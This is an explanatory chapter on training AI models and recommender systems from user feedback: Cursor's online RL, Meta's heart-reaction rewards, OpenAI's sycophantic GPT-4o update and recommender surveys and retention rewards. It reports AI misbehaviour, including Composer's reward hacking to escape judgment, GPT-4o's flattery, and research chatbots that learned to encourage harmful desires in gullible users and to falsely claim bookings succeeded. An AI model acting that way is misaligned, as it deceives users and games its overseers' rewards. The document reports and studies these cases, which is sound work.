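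Follow-up messages are more plentiful. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. In 26.5%, the user repeated a request with feedback, such as a correction or a missing detail, and in 4.8% the user repeated it without adding anything. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Satisfied users have little reason to write back, so the feedback in these messages is mostly about failures. But a dissatisfied user may also just close the window, and the log then looks the same as it would after a good answer.

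Developers of coding assistants can also measure whether users keep the code they accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its coding assistant, Copilot, had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more characters that users accepted and kept. The second measure is harder to inflate, because a model could raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only closing brackets, but these would add few characters.

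### Cursor Tab and the value of silence

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on whether programmers accept the model's suggestions. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor learns from this traffic, which exceeded 400 million requests a day at the time.

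A wrong suggestion is a distraction, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose that Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

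If the suggestion has a 40% chance of being accepted, showing it earns an average reward of 0.15, which is better than showing nothing. If the chance is 10%, the average reward is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Copilot handled the same problem differently in 2022, according to an analysis by Parth Thakkar that the Cursor team cites. A separate small model looked at 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions. It used a policy gradient method, the family of algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. These methods rely on a theorem:

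$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is a suggestion or the decision to show nothing, *R* is the reward and θ is the model's parameters. The left side is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the average reward, *J*. The right side is an average over the model's own choices. Cursor can estimate this average from its logs by checking which suggestions users accepted.

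The formula holds only if the choices come from the same model that the update will change. After one update, the logged choices come from the previous model, so Cursor releases the new version, or checkpoint, to users and records which suggestions they accept for use in the next update. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. This is online learning from live use, although each checkpoint stays fixed while users react to it. It could also be called very fast repeated rounds, since Anthropic's weekly rounds with paid raters took nearly a hundred times as long.

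The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but Tab interrupted them less often. Cursor did not give an uncertainty range for these figures or separate the effect of online training from that of any other changes to the model.

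### Composer's five-hour loop

In 2026, Cursor reported using a similar method for Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it.

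In each cycle, Cursor's editor first records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and calculates an update to all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and begins the next cycle. The whole process takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. The rewards are noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

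Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor did not publish the number of users or the margin of error.

Cursor also disclosed two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor had initially discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by issuing an invalid command, and it learned to do so on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

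In the other case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward never favoured a return to editing, and the rate of edits would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

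In both cases, Composer could avoid being judged. Tab can too, because it always gets a reward of 0 when it makes no suggestion, but Cursor allowed this on purpose and chose the other rewards to account for it. When an agent has many possible actions, it is easy to give it a similar way to avoid judgment by accident.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely in live training but harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. That helps only if their dissatisfaction lowers the reward. Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands, so its model wasn't penalized for them.

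According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT used a router, a smaller component that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals from live use, including when users switched models themselves, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct.

### Meta's heart reactions

If a programmer keeps a piece of code, it probably works, but a heart on a chat message is weaker evidence of a good answer. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with continued use of Meta AI. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are only correlations, and people who like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back. A difference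 of 10 percentage points is also 100 times the average share of messages with a heart, which is 0.1%.

Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model to predict whether a user would leave a heart on an answer. It used a million examples from real conversations, each containing an answer, up to ten turns before it, and a label of 1 if the user had left a heart or 0 if not. Meta included extra examples with hearts so that these made up 10% of the data. The model's loss was −log *p* if the user had left a heart and −log(1 − *p*) if not, where *p* was the probability the model gave to a heart.

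Users, unlike paid raters, had not compared two answers to the same prompt, so the predictor's scores could reflect how cheerful a user was instead of how good the answer was. To test whether single labels were good enough, Meta took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels predicted raters' choices only 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs. This is encouraging, but Anthropic's raters had judged every pair, whereas most messages without a heart on Meta AI came from users who had expressed no opinion.

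In tests on later conversations, the predictor scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Meta also used it to score ten earlier versions of its chatbot that Meta had not directly trained to attract hearts. Their average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions seen in live tests, so the predictor could help Meta decide which models to release.

Meta then used the predictor as a reward in training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, along with reward models for helpfulness and safety, with different prompts for each. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. As with Llama 2, Meta trained the policy on the best of several answers to each prompt, in this case four, and added a KL penalty. Meta trained three versions with different weights on hearts and tested each on live users with at least a million prompts.

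| Version | Weight on hearts | Messages with a heart | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.100% | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 0.110% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 0.128% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, or 28 more per 100,000 messages. The moderate version received 9.7% more, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The correct interval is probably wider, because Meta assigned users to versions at random but calculated the interval as if every prompt were independent, and one user can leave many hearts.

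Training on hearts mainly changed the chatbot's tone. Its answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. The largest gains came in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Training on hearts also made the chatbot say goodbye too often. Users tended to leave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish and the aggressive version kept wishing them a fantastic day and saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

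Hearts were also a poor guide to truth and safety. The predictor's scores did not reliably separate factual answers from false ones, and appropriate refusals sometimes scored low because people seldom gave them hearts. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward. Meta suggested that future training should reward hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

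### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious problem with users' approval in April 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT-4o, the default model. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) reports that when one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

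OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

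Suppose, for example, that a candid answer about the cafe gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.2 from a thumbs reward, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If we add the thumbs reward to the main reward with a weight of 0.3, the candid answer scores higher, 1.06 to 0.87. With a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.23 to 1.14.

Training can also turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. Suppose people choose an agreeable answer over an otherwise equal one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeable answer's reward is 0.2 higher. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by *e*<sup>0.2/0.1</sup>, or 7.4. If the starting model agreed 20% of the time, the trained one would agree 65% of the time.

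*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification and proposes a correction. The developer would choose the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the usual RLHF solution among those no more sycophantic than the starting model.

The thumbs data's contribution to the GPT-4o problem is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test with the thumbs reward removed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reported that OpenAI's teams reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI first described thumbs as part of how it normally taught its models, but later said that the update had introduced an additional reward based on them. These two accounts are hard to reconcile, though OpenAI may have used thumbs in another way before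 the update.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update:

- Its automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.
- Its safety tests focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users.
- In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. According to the Times, they preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.
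- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought that it felt slightly off.

The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training makes a model better at winning approval, a test of approval will make the model look like an improvement. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

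Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the Times reported that those updates included the version OpenAI had restored.

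OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to test for sycophancy before each release. It said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to take hands-on testing more seriously, try some models on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates.

For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI did not say whether the same grader produced both these figures and the training reward.

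The commercial pressure to please users continued. The Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that models could go much further in pursuit of users' approval. Their study is now a historical warning rather than evidence about current products. They trained small models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on feedback from simulated users. Training ran in repeated rounds and used KTO, an algorithm that learns from individual answers marked good or bad.

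In one setting, a user told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and gave positive feedback if the chatbot encouraged it. The chatbot learned to encourage such desires within a few rounds. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked.

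Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who did to 2%. The trained chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It distinguished the two groups by descriptions of the users' personalities, such as being gullible or dependent on the therapist. The results were similar when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

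Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish the therapist trained with 2% of such users from the original model. Mixing in safety data improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

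Paid raters are harder to target in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A deployed assistant may have a long conversation with the user to draw on, and some assistants can also use earlier conversations.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm. A later study provides some evidence that some real users also reward it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or wrote every message that a user sent to a romantic interest. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had the potential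 to severely distort a user's beliefs.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs up more often than average. Even a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the more disempowering one.

Sharma and colleagues did not show that Claude had learned to manipulate anyone, or that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had caused these conversations. They also note that some people may want to defer to an assistant. But a developer who rewarded thumbs-up ratings without anything to offset that reward would encourage more such conversations.

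### Learning from ordinary conversations

Complaints contain more information than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because users often explain what they wanted. Jin and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University turned such complaints into preference pairs. For example, if a user asked for statistics that were missing from an answer, a model rewrote the answer to include them. The rewrite became the preferred answer and the original became the rejected one. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a small Llama model on the remaining pairs.

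The method improved instruction-following and personalisation. In a separate mathematics experiment, simulated users pointed out the faulty step in a solution, and average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. For the main experiment, though, the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's answers in WildChat with new ones from Llama, so the users' complaints were about answers that were not in the training data.

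Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had less success in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They had a stronger model improve answers that users had complained about, then trained a model on the improved versions. This helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

When a user complains about an answer, the complaint may add a wish that was not in the original request. Training on the corrected answer then teaches the model to meet demands that most users never made. A comparison on one set of conversations suggests this. A stronger model wrote some answers that took the complaint into account and others from scratch. A reward model preferred the first kind 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, but 19% of the time when it saw only the original request.

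Identifying feedback is also difficult. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every user message after the first in a set of conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct. Using praise as a reward could do harm, because in conversations from a website where people compare chatbots, users often praised a model for going along with a jailbreak, an attempt to get around its safety rules.

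One problem with complaints, according to *WildReward* (2026), is that users often object even when a model is right to refuse a sensitive request. The project built a dataset of about 186,000 exchanges, labeled by how satisfied the user seemed, for training reward models. It left out messages that gave no clear signal but counted some follow-up questions as approval if they were close in topic and time to a message of praise.

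Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoided labels and reward models altogether. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The researchers then show the model the original question together with the complaint, and calculate how likely it would now be to write each token of its first answer. For the token *y*<sub>i</sub>, the training signal is

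$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where *x* is the conversation up to the answer, *o* is the user's next message and *y*<sub><i</sub> is the part of the answer already written. Suppose that the comma after "YES" originally had a probability of 60%, and that this falls to 10% once the model has seen the complaint. The signal is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.8, so training makes the comma less likely in that position. Tokens that become more likely after the complaint receive a positive signal.

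The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9% to 46.1%, but became slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in those conversations. Importance weighting could not be used to correct for the difference between those models and the one being trained, because the dataset did not include the token probabilities it requires. Kleine Buening and colleagues also designed a version that updates the model after each user message, but they tested how well it adapts to individuals only with simulated users.

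## How recommenders turn clicks, surveys and return visits into a reward

People scrolling through a video feed leave a record each time they watch, skip or like a video, but they rarely explain why, as a chatbot user who dislikes an answer might. Developers of recommender systems therefore have far more feedback than developers of chatbots, but most of it is ambiguous. They have to combine many kinds of reaction into one number that measures how good a recommendation was.

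### What a feed records

An impression is a record that an item appeared on somebody's screen. The other signals are reactions that follow one or more impressions.

| Signal | Volume | Delay | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | One for every item shown | None | An earlier version of the recommender chose the items |
| Click | Plentiful where people pick from a page of titles | Seconds | Favours catchy titles and items near the top |
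| Watch time | Nearly every video view | Until the viewing ends | Long videos can collect more minutes, and people leave videos running |
| Skip | Plentiful in feeds that play one video at a time | Seconds | The viewer may be in a hurry or have seen the video before |
| Like or share | A small share of views | Seconds to minutes | Some people like nearly everything, and many like nothing |
| Hide, dislike or report | Rare | Seconds to minutes | The buttons are often hard to find |
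| Survey answer | Very rare | Seconds | People who answer differ from people who don't |
| Return visit | At most one per visit | Hours to days | Habits, weekends and news events affect it |

Survey answers are the closest thing in the table to a paid rater's judgement, but they are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views and that users respond less than 2% of the time. Kuaishou therefore gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000. Companies still value these answers because a survey can record dissatisfaction as well as approval. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out that people also answer without being influenced by other users' answers.

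### Position bias and items nobody saw

A click depends on whether a person noticed an item as well as on whether they wanted it. A simple model multiplies the two:

$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{notice}\mid\text{position})\times P(\text{want}\mid\text{item})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people notice the top item on a page 90% of the time and the sixth item 30% of the time. If they click on the top item 18% of the time and the sixth 9%, the top item looks twice as good. But 0.18/0.9 is 20% and 0.09/0.3 is 30%, so people who noticed the sixth item were more likely to click on it. A developer can estimate how often people notice each position by moving items around at random. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reviews news experiments and cites a test on a Swiss news site in which the position of the recommendation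 box substantially changed how often readers clicked.

Order matters even in apps that show one video at a time, because some people leave before they reach the twentieth video.

This correction cannot help with an item that nobody saw. The item has no impressions or clicks, so the log contains no label for it. If training counts the missing clicks as a lack of interest, a new singer whom the recommender has never shown will stay hidden. More generally, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* that a policy that always picks what looks best so far may never discover better rewards elsewhere. A model can predict how people would react to an unseen item from their reactions to similar ones, but only showing it to someone will test the prediction.

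Surveys can have the same kind of gap. Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched a video for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so its surveys don't cover videos that people swipe away immediately. Meta avoided this gap in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) by showing surveys at random, whether the person had watched the video or skipped it.

### Adding the signals up

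The simplest reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call this a strong baseline but warn that pursuing it too far promotes clickbait. They suggest combining several reactions. If Netflix recommends the series *One Piece*, for example, the reward could depend on whether the member plays it, finishes it and gives it a thumbs up.

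The usual way to combine reactions is a weighted sum. A recommender has to choose a video before anyone reacts to it, so it predicts each reaction and adds up the predictions:

$$\text{score}(v)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(v)$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub>(*v*) is the predicted value of reaction *i* to video *v*, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. TikTok's ranking score has this form, according to *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024). The score adds weighted predictions of survey answers to scores for reactions such as likes and follows.

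Suppose a recommender must choose between a prank compilation and a bicycle repair lesson. It gives a weight of 1 to the share of the video the person will watch, 2 to the chance of a like and −5 to the chance that they hide the video. The numbers are invented.

| | Prank compilation | Bicycle repair |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share watched | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a like | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Chance of hiding it | 0.04 | 0.01 |
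| **Score from behaviour alone** | **0.80** | **0.71** |
| Chance of answering "satisfied" | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| **Score with a survey weight of 0.5** | **1.03** | **1.11** |

The pranks score higher than the bicycle lesson when the reward uses only behaviour. Adding the survey with a weight of 0.5 puts the bicycle lesson ahead for the same viewer and videos. The order changes at a weight of about 0.26, and the data give no basis for choosing a weight above or below that.

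Almost nobody will have answered a survey about either video, so the developer must predict the chances of "satisfied". It trains a model on the answers of the few people who responded, using what it knows about them and the videos, and applies the model to everyone else. Counting missing answers as zero would be wrong, since silence does not mean dissatisfaction. But the model can also be wrong. If it predicted a 0.65 chance of "satisfied" for the pranks instead of 0.45, their score would rise to 1.13 and they would again outscore the other video.

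Developers mostly set the weights by experiment. Pan and colleagues describe a cycle in which Netflix forms a hypothesis about what satisfies members, defines a new reward, trains a policy on it and runs an A/B test. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) explain in *GenRec* that Netflix also uses some rewards to balance films, series, games and live events according to its business goals. Other rewards give more weight to viewing that tends to precede a member's return or lead them to explore more of the catalogue.

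### Predicting the answers to surveys

TikTok asks some users whether they liked a video and others whether it was suitable for the platform. The users who answer are not typical. Suppose 100 keen users and 100 reluctant ones see a survey. The keen users answer half the time, and 80% of them like what they saw. The reluctant users answer a tenth of the time, and 40% of them like what they saw. TikTok would receive 60 answers, 44 of them positive, and conclude that 73% of users were happy, when the true figure is 60%.

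Yu and colleagues correct for this with a second model that predicts how likely each person is to answer. They weight each answer by one divided by that probability. In the example, a keen user's answer counts twice and a reluctant user's ten times, which gives (40 × 2 + 4 × 10) / (50 × 2 + 10 × 10), or 60%.

The correction helped most with people the model considered least likely to answer. In that quarter of responses, the survey predictor ranked a disliked video above another one 85.5% of the time, up from 71%. However, these people had still answered, and TikTok could not check its predictions for people who never do. The weighting also fails if people answer for reasons that the model's data doesn't capture, such as being annoyed by that particular video. Some people may also answer at random, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

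After TikTok launched the survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate fell by 2.06%.

YouTube said in 2021 that it asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five, and uses a model to predict the ratings of viewers who did not give one.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives more detail about a system for short videos on Facebook. Each day, Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the thousands of daily answers to correct for who was asked and who replied, then converts each to a yes or no. A small model learns to predict the yes-or-no answers from the main ranking model's existing predictions,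 such as the chance of a like, and new features describing the user and the video.

The surveys showed that when Meta's earlier rules for guessing interests marked a video as a match, the person agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this figure to 63.2% and found 66.1% of the real matches, up from 45.4%. More than a third of its positive predictions are still wrong, which may be why Meta gives high-scoring videos only a modest boost.

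Meta reported that in A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings became 5.4% more common and low ratings 6.84% less common. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, a large gain for a mature product, but Meta's post did not define total engagement or give a margin of error.

### Return visits as a delayed reward

Recommenders can use return visits as a reward because a satisfied customer should come back, but a return visit does not show which recommendations the customer liked. A Netflix member who renews a subscription may have enjoyed ten recommendations and disliked two. Pan and colleagues conclude that optimising for retention alone is impractical.

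Netflix instead uses proxy rewards, earlier reactions that tend to go with long-term satisfaction. Some of these are slow too, since a member might watch a few minutes of a show today and take weeks to finish it. If Netflix waited for the outcome, its recommendations would be out of date, especially for new titles, so it predicts the missing reactions from what the member has done so far and trains on observed and predicted reactions together. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) similarly handles delay by combining early signs and final outcomes into a running estimate of each item's long-term value. It reports that this did significantly better than using short-term proxies or waiting for the full reward, including in an A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

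Google researchers looked for good proxies in the logs of a platform with billions of users. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* compares people who initially visited equally often and identifies patterns of behaviour that predicted which of them would visit more often five months later. One pattern was watching or reading more varied content. The prediction alone does not show that more varied recommendations would make anyone return, so the researchers also tried the patterns as rewards in a recommender.

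Even carefully chosen proxies can mislead. Pan and colleagues often found that a model with better offline results left long-term satisfaction unchanged or lowered it in an A/B test. They usually blame a mismatch between the proxy and satisfaction, and adjust the reward.

Kuaishou used return visits directly. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between a user's last request for videos in one visit and their first request in the next. To keep these gaps short, the policy chose the weights in a sum like the one above. It chose eight new weights for each request, covering reactions such as watch time, likes and comments. The app then showed the six videos with the highest scores.

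A raw gap of ten hours is hard to interpret, because it is long for a heavy user and short for an occasional one. Kuaishou therefore divided it by an estimate of what to expect:

$$\text{cost}=\min\left(\frac{T}{(1-p)\,T_{\beta}},\;3\right)$$

*T* is the actual gap, *T*<sub>β</sub> is a threshold that 60% of gaps fall below, and *p* is the predicted chance that this user returns before the threshold. The denominator, (1 − *p*)*T*<sub>β</sub>, is a low estimate of the user's average gap, because a share 1 − *p* of gaps last at least *T*<sub>β</sub>. If the threshold is 20 hours, the denominator for a heavy user with *p* at 0.75 is 5 hours, and a ten-hour gap brings a penalty of 2. For an occasional user with *p* at 0.1, the denominator is 18 hours, and the same gap brings a penalty of 0.56.

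Kuaishou also trained separate policies for very active and less active users, so that heavy users would not dominate the learning. Training rewarded immediate watch time and interactions as well as return visits, because the time between visits is known only hours or days after the recommendations that may have caused it.

In a live test, the system's advantage over a standard method of searching for good weights grew for about 100 days. By then, users opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. The share of users returning the next day was only 0.053% higher, though Cai and colleagues say that even 0.01% is statistically significant at this scale. Kuaishou launched the system across its app.

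### PrefRec and preferences between histories

*PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents the method closest in form to chatbot training. The paper argues that it is hard to say how much one video contributed to a user's loyalty, but easy to compare two users' histories. If one user visits increasingly often while another visits less and less, a judge can say which history is better without scoring any single recommendation.

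PrefRec learns a reward from such comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry formula that chatbot developers use. The difference is that it adds up the predicted rewards over a whole history *H* of 100 requests before comparing:

$$P(H_1\succ H_0)=\sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{100}\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{100}\hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)\right)$$

Here *s* is the user's state at each request and *a* is the recommendation. If each history covers 100 requests and the rewards in one are higher by an average of 0.02 per request, its total is higher by 2 and the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. One comparison cannot show which of the 100 recommendations made that history better. With many comparisons, the model can learn which situations and recommendations tend to appear in the better histories. The recommender then trains on the learned rewards.

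Xue and colleagues formed 20,000 pairs of user histories from the logs of about 100,000 users of a short-video platform. Although the paper's title refers to "human preferences", a script judged the pairs, with no human involved. It scored each visit against the user's own average. If a user normally made five requests per visit, a visit with 16 scored 3 and a visit with four scored 0. The script then marked the history with the higher total as preferred.

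On logs from users left out of training, PrefRec scored 55% higher than the best alternative for visit frequency and 21% higher for visit length. The researchers estimated these scores by importance weighting and reported no live test. They also graded the policies with the same formula that the script had used to choose between histories. The experiment therefore shows that a model can recover a known engagement formula from comparisons and train a policy on it, but not that PrefRec can learn what people value. Even human judges would have struggled to tell what users valued, because they would have seen only how much other people used an app.

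Kuaishou later used real judgements from a survey that asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" They can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Li, He and colleagues pair videos that received better answers with videos that received worse ones, and use a version of DPO to train the main ranking model to favour the better-rated video in each pair. A separate part of the model learns from the surveys alone, so that the far more plentiful clicks and watch time do not outweigh them.

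Kuaishou tested this for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two settings, then deployed it. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one setting and 0.5% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. PrefRec's design resembles chatbot training more closely, but it matters more that this system uses people's judgments of videos they have just watched.

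### Engagement and what people say they want

Critics of engagement-based rewards argue that what people click on is not what they want. *Driving User Satisfaction via Reward Shaping in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2022), a paper from Google, acknowledges a "disconnect" between the two. For example, when Meta's old rules for guessing interests predicted a match, they were wrong more often than right. Holzleitner and colleagues cite a study of a popular Japanese news app in which low-quality articles often drew many clicks, but readers finished them less often than high-quality ones. They also describe a Google News experiment in which clicks on recommended articles rose by 30% but clicks on the site as a whole did not rise, apparently because the recommendations took readers from other parts of the page.

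Bakhshi and colleagues measured the divergence at Meta with three surveys in 18 countries. One asked whether a video matched the user's interests, one whether it was worth their time, and one how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the last question shared very little information with likes, watch time and other engagement signals. Adding those answers to a model that predicted who would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, so the low overlap was not due to random answers.

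Engagement is still related to satisfaction. Kuaishou users watched and interacted more than usual when they called a video satisfying, and less than usual when they called it unsatisfying. The changes that Meta and Kuaishou A/B tested also raised both satisfaction and engagement. But companies are less likely to launch or publish a change that pleases users but reduces watch time, so published tests probably make the two look more compatible than they are.

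Surveys and return visits therefore correct part of the problem, and how much they correct depends on the weight a company gives them. A survey predictor that relies on predicted clicks and likes, as Meta's partly does, can repeat some of their errors. Return visits are also biased. Kuaishou's reward counts a quicker return as a success whether the person enjoyed themselves or cannot break a habit.

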